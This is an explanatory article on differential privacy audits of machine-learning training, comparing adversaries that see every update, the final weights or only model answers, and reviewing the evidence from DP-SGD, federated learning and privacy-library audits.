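# Threat-model assumptions in privacy audits: what the adversary is assumed to observe

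## What a privacy audit measures and what its adversary may see

A machine-learning model can retain details of individual training records. Someone with access to the model can sometimes recover those details, or at least work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Differential privacy (DP) is the standard mathematical limit on this leakage. A privacy audit tests for the same leakage by experiment. The auditor attacks the training algorithm, counts how often the attack succeeds, and converts the count into a lower bound on how much the algorithm leaks about one record.

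The bound depends on what the attacker can observe and do. An auditor who watches every step of training can detect leakage that an auditor with access only to the finished model may miss. The bound also depends on whether the auditor may tamper with the training computation or only contribute a record. An audit's threat model is the list of what the adversary sees, knows and controls. Researchers disagree about which threat model to use, and their choices have produced results for the same algorithm ranging from almost no detectable leakage to nearly the theoretical maximum. Most of the evidence concerns one training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

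### Differential privacy and neighbouring datasets

A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. Under the add/remove convention, which fits audits best, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Other work replaces one record with another. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so ε for the same program can differ by about a factor of two between the conventions.

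The probabilities in the differential privacy inequality come only from the algorithm's randomness. The datasets are fixed, and the inequality must hold for every neighbouring pair, including pairs nobody would train on. So ε is a property of the training algorithm, not of a single trained model. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for failure, often 10⁻⁵. If δ is zero and a fair coin decides which of two neighbouring datasets the algorithm trains on, nobody who sees the output can name the right dataset with probability above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That limit is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

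The adversary in this definition knows both candidate datasets and only has to decide between them. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) treats this knowledge as part of the definition, not as an extra-strong assumption. The adversary does not know the algorithm's random draws.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent improves a model's parameters θ in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss for each one (the direction in which the model's error on that record grows fastest), and moves θ the opposite way. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a private version of this procedure was practical for neural networks. One step of the private version works as follows.

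1. Sample: each of the n training records enters the batch independently with probability q.
2. Clip: the program computes each sampled record's gradient gᵢ and, if its length exceeds a limit C, shrinks it to length C. In symbols, ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add noise: the program sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise Z with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size. The result is the noisy update g̃ₜ = (Σḡᵢ + Z)/(qn).
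4. Update: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·g̃ₜ, where η is the learning rate.

Clipping ensures that one record can shift the sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so the shift is at most 1/σ of the noise's standard deviation, and the privacy proof starts from this ratio.

### Why the proof treats every step as published

Training takes thousands of steps, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. Abadi and colleagues bounded how much each step depends on one record, then added up the bounds using a rule called composition. They did not directly bound how much the final parameters depend on one record because, in general, nobody has a useful and tight description of that dependence.

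A composition proof must account for dependence between steps, because the gradients at step t are computed at θₜ, which results from all the earlier noisy updates. The proof takes the earlier outputs as given. For any fixed history, step t is a sum with bounded influence plus fresh Gaussian noise, so its leakage is easy to bound. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, formalize this as an experiment of k rounds. In each round the adversary picks a pair of neighbouring datasets and a private mechanism, receives the mechanism's output, and uses it to plan the next round. Their theorem limits what the whole sequence of outputs can reveal.

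The theoretical ε of DP-SGD is therefore an upper bound on the leakage of the full list g̃₁, …, g̃_T. The bound holds even if the list is never published, but keeping the list secret does not lower the ε that the proof gives. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) state in *Adversary Instantiation* that the proof uses composition over visible steps because no other analysis is known for deep networks, although the final parameters of convex models can be analyzed directly.

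A sharper analysis can also lower the theoretical ε without any change to the program. For 10,000 steps with 1% sampling, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 9.34 from the best composition theorem then available and ε ≈ 1.26 from their own accounting. Both figures assume that the adversary sees the updates. One motive for auditing DP-SGD was to find out how much further better analysis could lower ε.

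### The audit as a guessing game

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used the definition of differential privacy to measure the privacy of DP-SGD. The auditor plays both roles of the adversary, which Nasr and colleagues call the crafter and the distinguisher, and an honest trainer carries out the step between them.

The crafter chooses a dataset D and a canary z, the record or gradient that the audit will try to detect. The trainer flips a coin to decide whether to train on D alone or on D with z added. The distinguisher, who knows D and z, receives whatever the threat model allows and guesses whether z was included. Typically the distinguisher computes the trained model's loss on the canary and guesses "present" if the loss is below some threshold, since models tend to fit the records they were trained on. A mislabelled or out-of-place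 image makes a good canary because a model that wasn't trained on it will almost certainly misclassify it. An auditor who can see the updates can also measure how far each one points along the canary's gradient.

One guess carries almost no information, so the auditor repeats the game many times and counts errors. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without the canary in which the distinguisher guessed "present", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of runs with the canary in which it guessed "absent". *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the general pipeline, in which the auditor scores each run, uses a threshold to turn scores into guesses, computes confidence limits on the two error rates, and converts those limits into ε.

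### From error rates to an audited ε

The conversion follows from the definition in two lines. Let S be the set of outputs on which the distinguisher guesses "present". Then Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is 1 − FNR and Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is FPR, and the DP inequality, with the datasets in the appropriate order, becomes 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ. Applying the same reasoning to the outputs outside S gives a mirror image. Rearranged, the two are

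FPR + e^ε·FNR ≥ 1 − δ  and  FNR + e^ε·FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Kairouz and colleagues prove that these conditions, required of every test and every neighbouring pair, are equivalent to (ε, δ)-DP. No attack on a private algorithm can push both errors close to zero. Turned around, an attack that does have small errors forces ε to be large. Solving for ε gives

audited ε = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR⁺)/FNR⁺], ln[(1 − δ − FNR⁺)/FPR⁺], 0 }.

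The plus signs mark upper confidence limits, which are needed because the auditor sees only a finite number of games and the observed error rates may be lower than the true ones. Auditors usually compute these limits with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of falling below the true error rate, the resulting ε is a lower bound with 95% confidence. Jagielski and colleagues stress that this confidence depends only on the randomness of the repeated runs and requires no model of how the algorithm behaves.

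An experiment by Nasr and colleagues shows how much the confidence limits can lower an estimate. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with a theoretical guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The canary was an ordinary record picked at random, and the distinguisher saw only the model's answers. In 1,000 trials the attack had a true positive rate of 0.017, hence an FNR of 0.983, and an FPR of 0.002. With these observed rates, the second formula gives ln(0.01699/0.002) ≈ 2.14. The first gives only 0.015, because the second formula gives the higher value when an attack rarely labels a record "present" but is usually right when it does. But two false positives in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.0072, and 17 true positives with a true rate as low as 0.0099. Allowing for this sampling uncertainty lowers the estimate from 2.14 to ln(0.0099/0.0072)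 ≈ 0.32, close to the 0.31 that Nasr and colleagues report.

The same uncertainty limits the ε that any audit of this kcan report. Suppose the distinguisher makes no errors in 1,000 runs without the canary and 1,000 with it. An attack with a true error rate p would produce 1,000 error-free runs with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is above 2.5% when p is below 0.00368. The upper confidence limit on each error rate therefore cannot be lower than 0.00368, and the audited ε cannot exceed ln(0.99632/0.00368) ≈ 5.60, even if the algorithm provides no privacy. Jagielski and colleagues work out a similar case in which 500 error-free trials certify an ε of 4.54 at 99% confidence.

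Running more trials raises the largest ε an audit can certify, but only slowly. The upper limit on each error rate shrinks roughly as 3.7/n for n trials, so ten times as many trials add only about 2.3 to the largest certifiable ε. Certifying ε = 8 would take some 11,000 trials on each dataset without an error. If the auditor uses only the model's final output, each trial requires a complete training run. When an audit of 1,000 trials reports an ε of 5 and the theoretical ε is 10, the gap may be due only to the number of trials.

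### Trade-off curves and Gaussian DP

A pair (ε, δ) describes an algorithm's privacy only coarsely. Moving the distinguisher's threshold trades false positives against false negatives, and describing the full trade-off takes a curve. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines the trade-off curve of two output distributions as the function that gives, for each permitted FPR α, the smallest FNR that any test can reach. If the outputs carry no information about the canary, no test can do better than guessing, and the curve is the straight line 1 − α. The further the curve falls below that line, the more the algorithm leaks.

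The most important curves for DP-SGD describe how well a single draw can distinguish two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. The lowest false negative rate achievable at false positive rate α is G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private (μ-GDP) if, for every neighbouring pair of datasets, its outputs are at least that hard to distinguish. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can hold both error rates to 0.07.

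Gaussian noise fits this description exactly. A quantity that one record can shift by at most C, released with noise of standard deviation σC, is μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ. Composition becomes a matter of squares:

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²).

If every record takes part in every step, T steps of DP-SGD have μ = √T/σ. The conversion back to the usual parameters is also exact, and it gives a δ for each choice of ε:

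δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

With σ = 10 and 100 steps, for example, μ is 1, and solving the formula at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε ≈ 4.4. Each step alone has ε ≈ 0.34 at the same δ, so adding the steps' values would give ε ≈ 34. When batches are sampled at random, a step's curve is no longer exactly Gaussian, so auditors compute it numerically.

An audit can get a tighter estimate of ε from fewer observations by estimating μ first. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) computes μ as Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR⁺) − Φ⁻¹(FNR⁺) and then converts it to ε. In one example, a Gaussian mechanism has a true ε of 1 and the attack is optimal at an FPR of about 0.23. The inequalities of the previous section would give ε = 0.3 for this attack even after infinitely many trials, because they are sharp only at very small error rates. In the paper's experiments,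 converting error rates to ε with those inequalities took 100 million observations to come close to the theoretical value, while the Gaussian conversion through μ took 1,000.

This saving depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve. If a thousand trials on each dataset are all perfect, the Gaussian formula gives μ ≈ 5.4, which converts to an ε of about 36 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct conversion gave only 5.6 from the same counts. The difference comes entirely from inferring rare events from common ones, which is only as reliable as the assumed shape.

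### What the adversary observes and what the adversary inserts

Papers often sort audits into "white-box" and "black-box", but the labels are ambiguous. In the 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues, "black-box" describes an adversary who plants one example before training and observes the finished model. Elsewhere it means an adversary who can only query the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) avoid this ambiguity by describing an audit along two separate axes.

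Privacy audits differ partly in what they assume the adversary observes. A full-state adversary sees the model's parameters at every step, and therefore every noisy update, but not the individual gradients or the noise that went into it. A hidden-state adversary sees only the final model's weights. A query-only adversary sees only the final model's answers, which may be full probabilities, labels alone or generated text. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) includes a "data audit" with a still weaker adversary, which has no access to the model and sees only a finite set of synthetic examples that the model generated.

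The other axis is what the auditor can insert into training. The weakest auditor uses an ordinary record as the canary. A stronger one crafts an input, such as an image designed to have a detectable effect on the model, but the training code still computes its gradient. With a gradient canary, the auditor instead chooses a vector of length C and adds it directly to the gradient sum, so the canary always has the greatest influence that clipping permits. The strongest auditor also chooses all the other training data. The definition of DP permits this because it covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, but the resulting model may be useless.

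The six adversaries that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2021 show how the axes combine.

| Setting | What the adversary observes | What the adversary inserts |
|---|---|---|
| API access | The final model's answers | A random ordinary record |
| Static poison | The final model | A crafted record |
| Intermediate poison | Every intermediate model | A crafted record |
| Adaptive poison | Every intermediate model | A record crafted anew as training proceeds |
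| Gradient attack | Every intermediate model | A chosen gradient |
| Dataset attack | Every intermediate model | A chosen gradient, with the rest of the dataset also chosen |

With each row down the table, the adversary gains power on one axis or the other and never loses any. But the table does not cover every combination. For instance, it has no adversary who inserts gradients and sees only the final model, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of inserting gradients from the effect of seeing the updates.

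### Which way a bound carries over

Results obtained with different adversaries are connected by a simple fact about training. Write out the updates one after another and the final model is

θ_T = θ₀ − η·(g̃₁ + g̃₂ + … + g̃_T).

A full-state adversary, who has the starting point and the list of updates, can add them up to get the final model. This adversary can therefore run any test on the final model, with exactly the same errors, and may also have better tests. Similarly, an adversary with the final weights can put any query to the model that a query-only adversary could. Kairouz and colleagues prove the general result, called the data-processing inequality, that processing an output without going back to the data never makes two datasets easier to tell apart.

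Now give each level of observation its own true ε, the smallest value that holds at a given δ for every neighbouring pair and every test available at that level. If the rules for insertion stay the same, the values line up:

audited ε (query-only) ≤ true ε (query-only) ≤ true ε (hidden-state) ≤ true ε (full-state) ≤ theoretical ε.

The first inequality holds at the audit's confidence level, and the last holds if the proof and the code are correct. A lower bound also applies to any adversary who sees more. If an auditor demonstrates ε ≥ 2 using only the model's answers, then ε ≥ 2 also holds against an adversary who has the weights or the updates. An upper bound also applies to any adversary who sees less, so a proof about the full list of updates protects a company that releases only the final model. The reverse inferences fail. A lower bound of 3.9 from a full-state audit does not show how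 much the final model leaks, and a proof that covers only the final model offers no protection where the updates are exposed, as they are to the parties in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by exchanging updates.

A similar ordering holds for insertion, but only if the auditor can compute the canary's gradient from the current parameters. An input canary produces a clipped gradient at each step, and an auditor with gradient access could insert that gradient directly. The gradient of a fixed image changes as the model changes, so the auditor would have to recompute it at each step. Inserting a gradient fixed before training starts is a different attack and not necessarily a stronger one. The rule also cannot rank two adversaries when one can observe more and the other can insert more.

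A low audited ε can have several explanations. The CIFAR-10 audit above found 0.31 against a theoretical 4, and that gap could come from any link in the chain. The attack may be weak, the trials may be too few, hiding the updates may really reduce leakage, or the proof may be loose. Nasr and colleagues asked whether the theorem was pessimistic or the attack was weak, and they could find out only by running stronger attacks.

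### Refuting a claim and proving one

If the audited ε is higher than the theoretical ε, the proof or the code is wrong, barring the small chance of error that the confidence limits allow for. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an audit of the open-source implementation of a new training method, backpropagation clipping, with a claimed guarantee of (0.21, 10⁻⁵)-DP. The audit's lower bound on ε exceeded 0.21 at a confidence of 99.9999999%, because of a bug in the implementation.

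An audit can refute a privacy guarantee even with a weak adversary. If an attack that only queries the model shows leakage above the theoretical ε, it also refutes the guarantee against an adversary who sees the full state, because that adversary could run the same attack. However, the claim must cover the attack. If a developer claims a given ε only against people who see the final model, an audit that finds more leakage by using the intermediate updates does not refute that claim.

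An audit cannot prove that a privacy guarantee holds, because it tries particular datasets, particular canaries and a particular test, while the guarantee covers all of them. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) calls an audit valid if, with high probability, its lower bound does not exceed the true privacy parameter, and asymptotically tight if, for some pair of datasets, the bound approaches the true parameter as the number of runs grows. The classic repeated-training audit has both properties, but asymptotic tightness only promises that a suitable pair of datasets exists, and the auditor still has to find it.

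Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, found that someone who can only run an algorithm would need an infeasible number of runs to verify its privacy at the parameter values people normally consider reasonable. For pure DP, where δ is zero, *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) reports the stronger result that no tester with a finite number of queries exists. For example, an output that occurs once in a trillion runs with the canary and never without it breaks pure DP completely, but no realistic audit would observe it.

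An auditor's failure to refute a privacy guarantee does not show that the implementation satisfies it. The audit's confidence level accounts for chance in the runs of one attack, not for attacks that nobody tried. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they say at one point that such a failure can assure users, at some level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. They also note that a loose audit, one that would pass a program leaking twice its stated bound, is of little use for finding bugs. Jagielski and colleagues had made a more modest case from the start. They thought it hopeless to anticipate every future attack, and compared auditing to cryptanalysis, where years of failed attempts to break a cipher inform people's trust in it without proving it secure.

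## The case for an adversary who sees every update

When an audit tests the ε that a proof assigns to DP-SGD, the proof specifies the adversary, who sees every noisy update, knows the rest of the data and may choose the gradient that the extra record contributes. Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe this as the main threat model of the DP-SGD analysis. The argument for auditing with this adversary is that a weaker one may exploit only a small part of a leak, so an audit built on the weaker one can pass broken code.

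In one of their own experiments, they audited CIFAR-10 models with a theoretical ε of 8 by querying only the finished models, and found an ε of about 1.6. If a faulty program claimed ε = 2 but really had ε = 8, an audit of the same strength would again report about 1.6. Since that is below the claimed value, the audit would miss the fault.

A weak adversary can find large faults. An audit of finished models, for example, revealed the bug in backpropagation clipping described earlier. The full-state adversary is most useful for catching smaller faults and for testing whether the proof is loose. The 2021 experiments had only partly answered the second question. The audited ε came close to the theoretical one when the adversary chose the entire training set, but with ordinary CIFAR-10 data and a chosen gradient, it stayed below 1 at a theoretical ε of 8. The proof might therefore have been tight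 only for unrealistic datasets.

### The 2023 audit step by step

The 2023 audit uses a gradient canary and treats each training step as a separate guessing game. One step goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws two batches independently from the same training set and computes the gradient of each record in them.
2. The trainer adds the canary to the second batch. The canary is a gradient with the value C, the clipping limit, in one randomly chosen coordinate and zero everywhere else.
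3. The trainer clips and sums the gradients of each batch and adds fresh noise to each sum.
4. The auditor computes the dot product of the canary with each noisy sum. This gives one score with the canary present and one without.

At the next step the canary moves to a new coordinate. A training run of 2,500 steps produces 2,500 scores of each kind.

The dot product works well as a score because it picks out the one coordinate that the canary changed. Call that coordinate j, and let Sⱼ be the sum of the other records' clipped gradients there. The noise Zⱼ has standard deviation σC. Dividing both scores by C² gives

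without the canary: (Sⱼ + Zⱼ)/C  and  with the canary: (Sⱼ + Zⱼ)/C + 1.

A large network spreads each gradient over many coordinates, so Sⱼ is usually small compared with the noise. When it is, the scores follow two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation σ. The means are therefore μ = 1/σ standard deviations apart, which equals the proven upper limit for one step without batch sampling.

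To estimate μ, the auditor picks a threshold, counts the false positives and false negatives, and applies the Gaussian formula from the previous section to the upper confidence limits on their rates. With enough scores, the choice of threshold hardly matters, because for any threshold z, Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) equals z/σ and Φ⁻¹(FNR) equals (z − 1)/σ, so the difference is always 1/σ.

The last stage calculates an ε for the whole run from the leakage measured for one step. The auditor finds the noise level that would produce that leakage, then uses standard privacy accounting to compose all the steps, including the effect of batch sampling. In the earlier example of 100 steps with a total ε of about 4.4, each step has μ = 0.1. If the audit can certify only μ = 0.09 per step, composition gives μ = 0.9 and ε ≈ 3.9 for the run.

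The audit processes two batches at every step instead of one, so it takes about as much compute as two training runs. The query-only audit mentioned above needed 2,000 trained models.

### How close the audit came to the theoretical ε

The table gives the Bayesian estimates from Nasr and colleagues, each of which is the lower end of a 95% credible interval. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records. The last row uses images with random pixels and random labels.

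| Data and network | Theoretical ε = 1 | Theoretical ε = 4 | Theoretical ε = 8 | Theoretical ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.95 | 3.73 | 7.09 | 13.95 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional network | 0.94 | 3.80 | 7.12 | 13.80 |
| Purchase | 0.89 | 3.60 | 6.94 | 13.80 |
| Random images, wide ResNet | 0.90 | 3.52 | 7.12 | 15.14 |

Researchers call an audit tight when its audited ε comes this close to the theoretical value. The audited ε depends somewhat on the statistical method, and Clopper–Pearson limits on the wide ResNet's scores gave 5.80 instead of 7.09. Even so, the results settle the question that the 2021 experiments left open. The wide ResNet was trained on natural data and was accurate enough to be usable, with 79% test accuracy at ε = 8. Against an adversary who sees every update and inserts a gradient, better mathematics could lower the theoretical ε only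 slightly.

The similarity of the rows also shows that the method does not measure how much of a real photograph the model retains. The score depends on the clipping limit and the noise, and hardly at all on what the network has learned. The audit tests whether the noise is large enough to hide one vector of length C, so its results are nearly the same for photographs and random pixels. When the team used crafted images rather than gradients as canaries, the results did vary with the network.

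### The planted bugs

Nasr and colleagues planted three faults in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27 to test whether the audit could find them. For this test, they audited single steps, without composition or batch sampling.

The first bug was that the code averaged the gradients before clipping and clipped only the average, which lets a record with a huge gradient dominate the batch. The audit put ε above 35. Older methods of converting the scores also gave bounds above the claimed ε, but the best was below 10, so a developer might have concluded that the program still offered some privacy.

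The second bug limited the program's random number generator to 100 different seeds, so only 100 noise vectors were possible. The official DP-SGD example for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, once had a similar bug, which reused a seed when adding noise to different groups of parameters. The audit detected the planted bug, but the usual conversion from error rates to ε did not.

In the third case, the program added too little noise. This can happen when several machines share the work, each adds noise to its own average, and the program combines the results. The audit detected a violation when the true ε was 1.57, while the other conversion methods missed it even at 2.17.

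A program with a true ε of 1.57 leaks only slightly more than one with an ε of 1.27, and the query-only audit could not have distinguished them. This is the best evidence that the full-state adversary is useful for debugging. However, the auditors planted the three faults themselves, all in the clipping and the noise, which the canary tests directly.

### Who sees the updates in practice

The full-state adversary also has real counterparts outside testing, most clearly in federated learning. A central server sends the current model to a group of clients, often phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update. The server combines the clipped updates with noise, updates the model, and starts the next round. Annamalai and colleagues note that such algorithms inherently disclose intermediate updates.

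The server holds every version of the model, and subtracting one version from the next reveals the noisy update between them. A client receives the model only in the rounds it joins, but an attacker who controls several devices could collect some or all of the versions, as *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) points out.

Federated learning can also make the gradient canary realistic. A client sends an update rather than a training example, so a client running modified software could send any vector. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) assumes instead that secure software on the device prevents this, so the attacker can choose only the data on which the client trains. Which assumption fits depends on how well the operator controls the client's software.

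People who download published checkpoints see some of what this adversary sees. If the developer publishes the model after every step, they can recover every noisy update. If the developer publishes it every thousand steps, the difference between two checkpoints gives only the sum of a thousand updates, so the contribution of a training record used in one of those steps is obscured by the noise from all thousand. The composition proof covers both cases, but an audit that assumes every update is visible describes only the first.

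A third group is insiders, such as engineers with access to a training cluster, who may be able to read saved checkpoints and logs that the public never sees. An insider who can also open the training data has no need to attack the model, and DP-SGD's guarantee does not cover one who can read the gradients before the program adds noise. The full-state adversary fits an insider who can see the checkpoints but not the data.

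### What secure aggregation hides

Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any single one. This protects clients against a curious server, but it does not reduce what the full-state adversary observes, because that adversary already sees only noisy sums.

Where the noise is added matters more. Maddock and colleagues assume that a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that its operator cannot inspect, sums the updates and adds the noise. The server then receives exactly the noisy sum that the proof covers. If the server adds the noise itself, it sees the exact sum first, so the guarantee protects users from everyone except the server.

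Trusted hardware on the clients' devices could hide the intermediate versions of the model from participants. Andrew and colleagues describe clients that train a model without being able to read its parameters. An adversary who sees only the final model would be more realistic in such a system.

### Audits made for federated learning

An auditor of a federated system may know little about the data on people's devices and usually cannot repeat the training, which may take weeks. The guarantee is also defined per user, so neighbouring datasets differ in all of one user's data rather than in a single record.

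In the CANIFE audit, a rogue client crafts a training example, called a canary, and looks for its trace in the noisy sum. The client simulates other participants with public data and adjusts the canary, pixel by pixel for an image, until its gradient is nearly perpendicular to everyone else's updates and at least as long as the clipping limit. The auditor then freezes the model and runs 100 mock rounds, inserting the canary in about half of them. The score is again a dot product. Each audit gives an ε for one round. The auditor estimates the noise level from that ε and uses the estimate to compose the rounds until the next audit.

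In a simple test on CIFAR-10, with one image per client and 64 clients per round, the attack worked almost as well as theory permits. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.478, compared with 0.423 for the noise, which corresponds to a μ of about 2.1 instead of the theoretical 2.4. On more realistic federated datasets, Maddock and colleagues found a per-round ε four to five times below the theoretical value. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they found an ε of about 6 for the whole run, against a theoretical 50.

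They read the difference as a sign that the guarantee overstates practical leakage, but some of the difference comes from the audit. With 100 trials, the audit's estimate of the per-round ε cannot exceed 3.89, however much the system leaks. The canary is also imperfect, because its designer has to guess what the other clients' updates will look like.

Andrew and colleagues avoid that guesswork by adding canary clients to the ordinary training run, each of which returns a random vector scaled to the clipping limit. In a model with millions of parameters, two random directions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so the auditor doesn't have to design the canary or know the data. Each canary's score is the cosine of the angle between it and an update, so one training run with a thousand canaries produces a thousand scores.

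If the adversary sees every update, the auditor scores each canary by its highest cosine with any round's update, then compares these scores with those of another thousand random vectors that never took part in training. For an adversary who sees only the final model, the auditor uses the cosine between the canary and that model. The main test used a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on Stack Overflow posts. Each of 341,000 clients took part in exactly one of 2,048 rounds.

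| Theoretical ε | Estimate, all updates | 95% lower bound, all updates | Estimate, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The estimates come from fitting normal curves to the scores, and they can be too high, as with the estimate of 382 against a theoretical 300. Andrew and colleagues warn against treating them as formal bounds. The lower bounds are safer, but with this many canaries they cannot exceed 6.24.

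The drop in the last row occurs because the theoretical ε assumes an adversary who knows in which round the target took part, whereas this attack has to search all 2,048 rounds. At that noise level, the canary is at most 4.3 standard deviations above the noise in its own round. The highest of 2,048 draws of pure noise is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above average, so a canary that took part is hard to tell from one that didn't. At a theoretical ε of 100, the canary is about 10 standard deviations above the noise, so having to search every round barely weakens the attack. Two adversaries who both see every update can therefore get very different results if only one of them knows the target's round.

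A direct comparison suggests that CANIFE's figures are too low. The test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with a theoretical ε of 34.5. CANIFE's estimates of ε averaged 0.88, while the estimate from random gradient canaries was 6.8. An attack using random gradient canaries also established a lower bound of 1.82. The true ε could be anywhere from 1.82 to 34.5, and CANIFE's average is below that range.

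*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) combines evidence across rounds by adding up each canary's scores over the whole training run. It models the normalized sum as a normal variable instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. It reports a clear advantage in experiments on composed methods such as DP-SGD and DP-FTRL (a private training method that does not depend on random sampling of clients).

### What a step-by-step audit can miss

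The main objection to the 2023 step-by-step audit is that it does not test the program people will run. Annamalai and colleagues call an audit end-to-end if it leaves the program unmodified and looks only at its real output. The step-by-step audit does not qualify, because the auditor has to modify the training loop to insert a gradient. Annamalai and colleagues warn that such audits may miss a large class of bugs.

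Where the canary enters determines which code the audit tests. A gradient canary skips the loading of records and the computation of their gradients, so it cannot reveal a fault in either. Nasr and colleagues describe inserting the canary among the records' gradients before clipping, but their pseudocode adds it after the noise. The two are equivalent if the program is correct. However, the pseudocode version would give nearly the same scores whether or not the clipping worked, so an auditor who wants to test the clipping has to insert the canary before it.

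A second objection is that the audit treats steps one by one, while composition assumes that each step uses fresh noise. Suppose a faulty program draws one noise vector and uses it in every step. The canary moves to a new coordinate each time, so the scores would still look like properly random noise. But anyone holding two consecutive updates could remove the noise completely by subtracting one from the other. The proof's adversary could do this, but the audit doesn't test for it. Andrew and colleagues make a similar criticism of CANIFE, whose total also depends on independent noise and on clients joining each round at random, which rarely happens in real federated systems.

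Batch sampling is the most serious gap. In most of their experiments, Nasr and colleagues inserted the canary in every step, and they acknowledge that the audit would probably miss a biased sampling method. Much of the privacy can depend on sampling. In the earlier example from Abadi and colleagues, 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and 1% sampling gave an ε of about 1.26. If a fault put one person's record in every batch, that record would have μ = √10,000/4 = 25 and an ε of about 418. The audit would measure each step correctly, assume 1% sampling in the final calculation, and report an ε of about 1.26 or less.

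Defenders can reply that an end-to-end audit covers these faults only in principle. It runs the real sampler and gradient code but has to detect the effect in the finished model. In their review of 45 papers, Annamalai and colleagues found only one audit of DP-SGD that was both end-to-end and tight, and it worked for simple logistic regression models. An audit that reports an epsilon of 1.6 when the true value is 8 will also miss many sampling faults.

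Another reply is that testing parts separately is normal practice in software development. The canary was deliberately included in every step to isolate the clipping and the noise from the sampling. An engineer can check the sampler more simply, without a privacy attack, by running it many times and counting how often each record appears and which records appear together. On this view, the step-by-step audit is one of several tests a developer needs, and the objections show what the others are.

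### Grey-box audits of privacy libraries

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, published in February 2026, develops this approach into a general tool called Re:cord-play. The method is "grey-box" because the auditor can follow the program's internal steps but does not have to examine the code of basic components such as the Gaussian noise function.

The tool runs the program on a dataset D and records the inputs and outputs of every noise function, along with the state of the random number generator. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset D′ with the same random draws, but replaces the noise functions' outputs with the recorded ones. Everything outside those functions should now behave identically. If the program takes a different branch or computes a different setting, private data has leaked into a part of the code that should not depend on it. The tool also compares each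 noise function's inputs across the two runs. If they differ by more than the program's declared limit, the noise is too small.

These checks need no statistics and run about as fast as ordinary software tests. For components the auditor doesn't trust, an extended version runs each one many times on the two recorded inputs, estimates its leakage, and composes the results.

The audit covered 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, many of them ordinary programming mistakes. SmartNoise, a toolkit from Microsoft and the OpenDP project, limited extreme values in the data but then computed a covariance from the original data. IBM's Diffprivlib set the noise for a linear regression using only the lower end of a variable's range. A synthetic-data program from MOSTLY AI ran two private computations on the same column but counted the privacy loss from only one, so the real ε could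 be twice the reported figure.

The finding most relevant to DP-SGD concerns Opacus, Meta's library for private training. Its set-up function calculates the expected batch size from the exact size of the dataset, which is private when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. The leak matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, but it remained in the code. The 2023 audit would have missed the Opacus leak because both of its batches come from a dataset of the same size.

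Opacus also mishandled infinite values and "not a number" entries, which can pass a clipping check undetected because comparisons with them return false. A gradient canary of exactly the permitted length never triggers that fault. The tool found no violations in the DP-SGD code of Google DeepMind's JAX-Privacy or in TensorFlow Privacy. The count of 13 bugs is incomplete because the auditors stopped at the first bug in each implementation.

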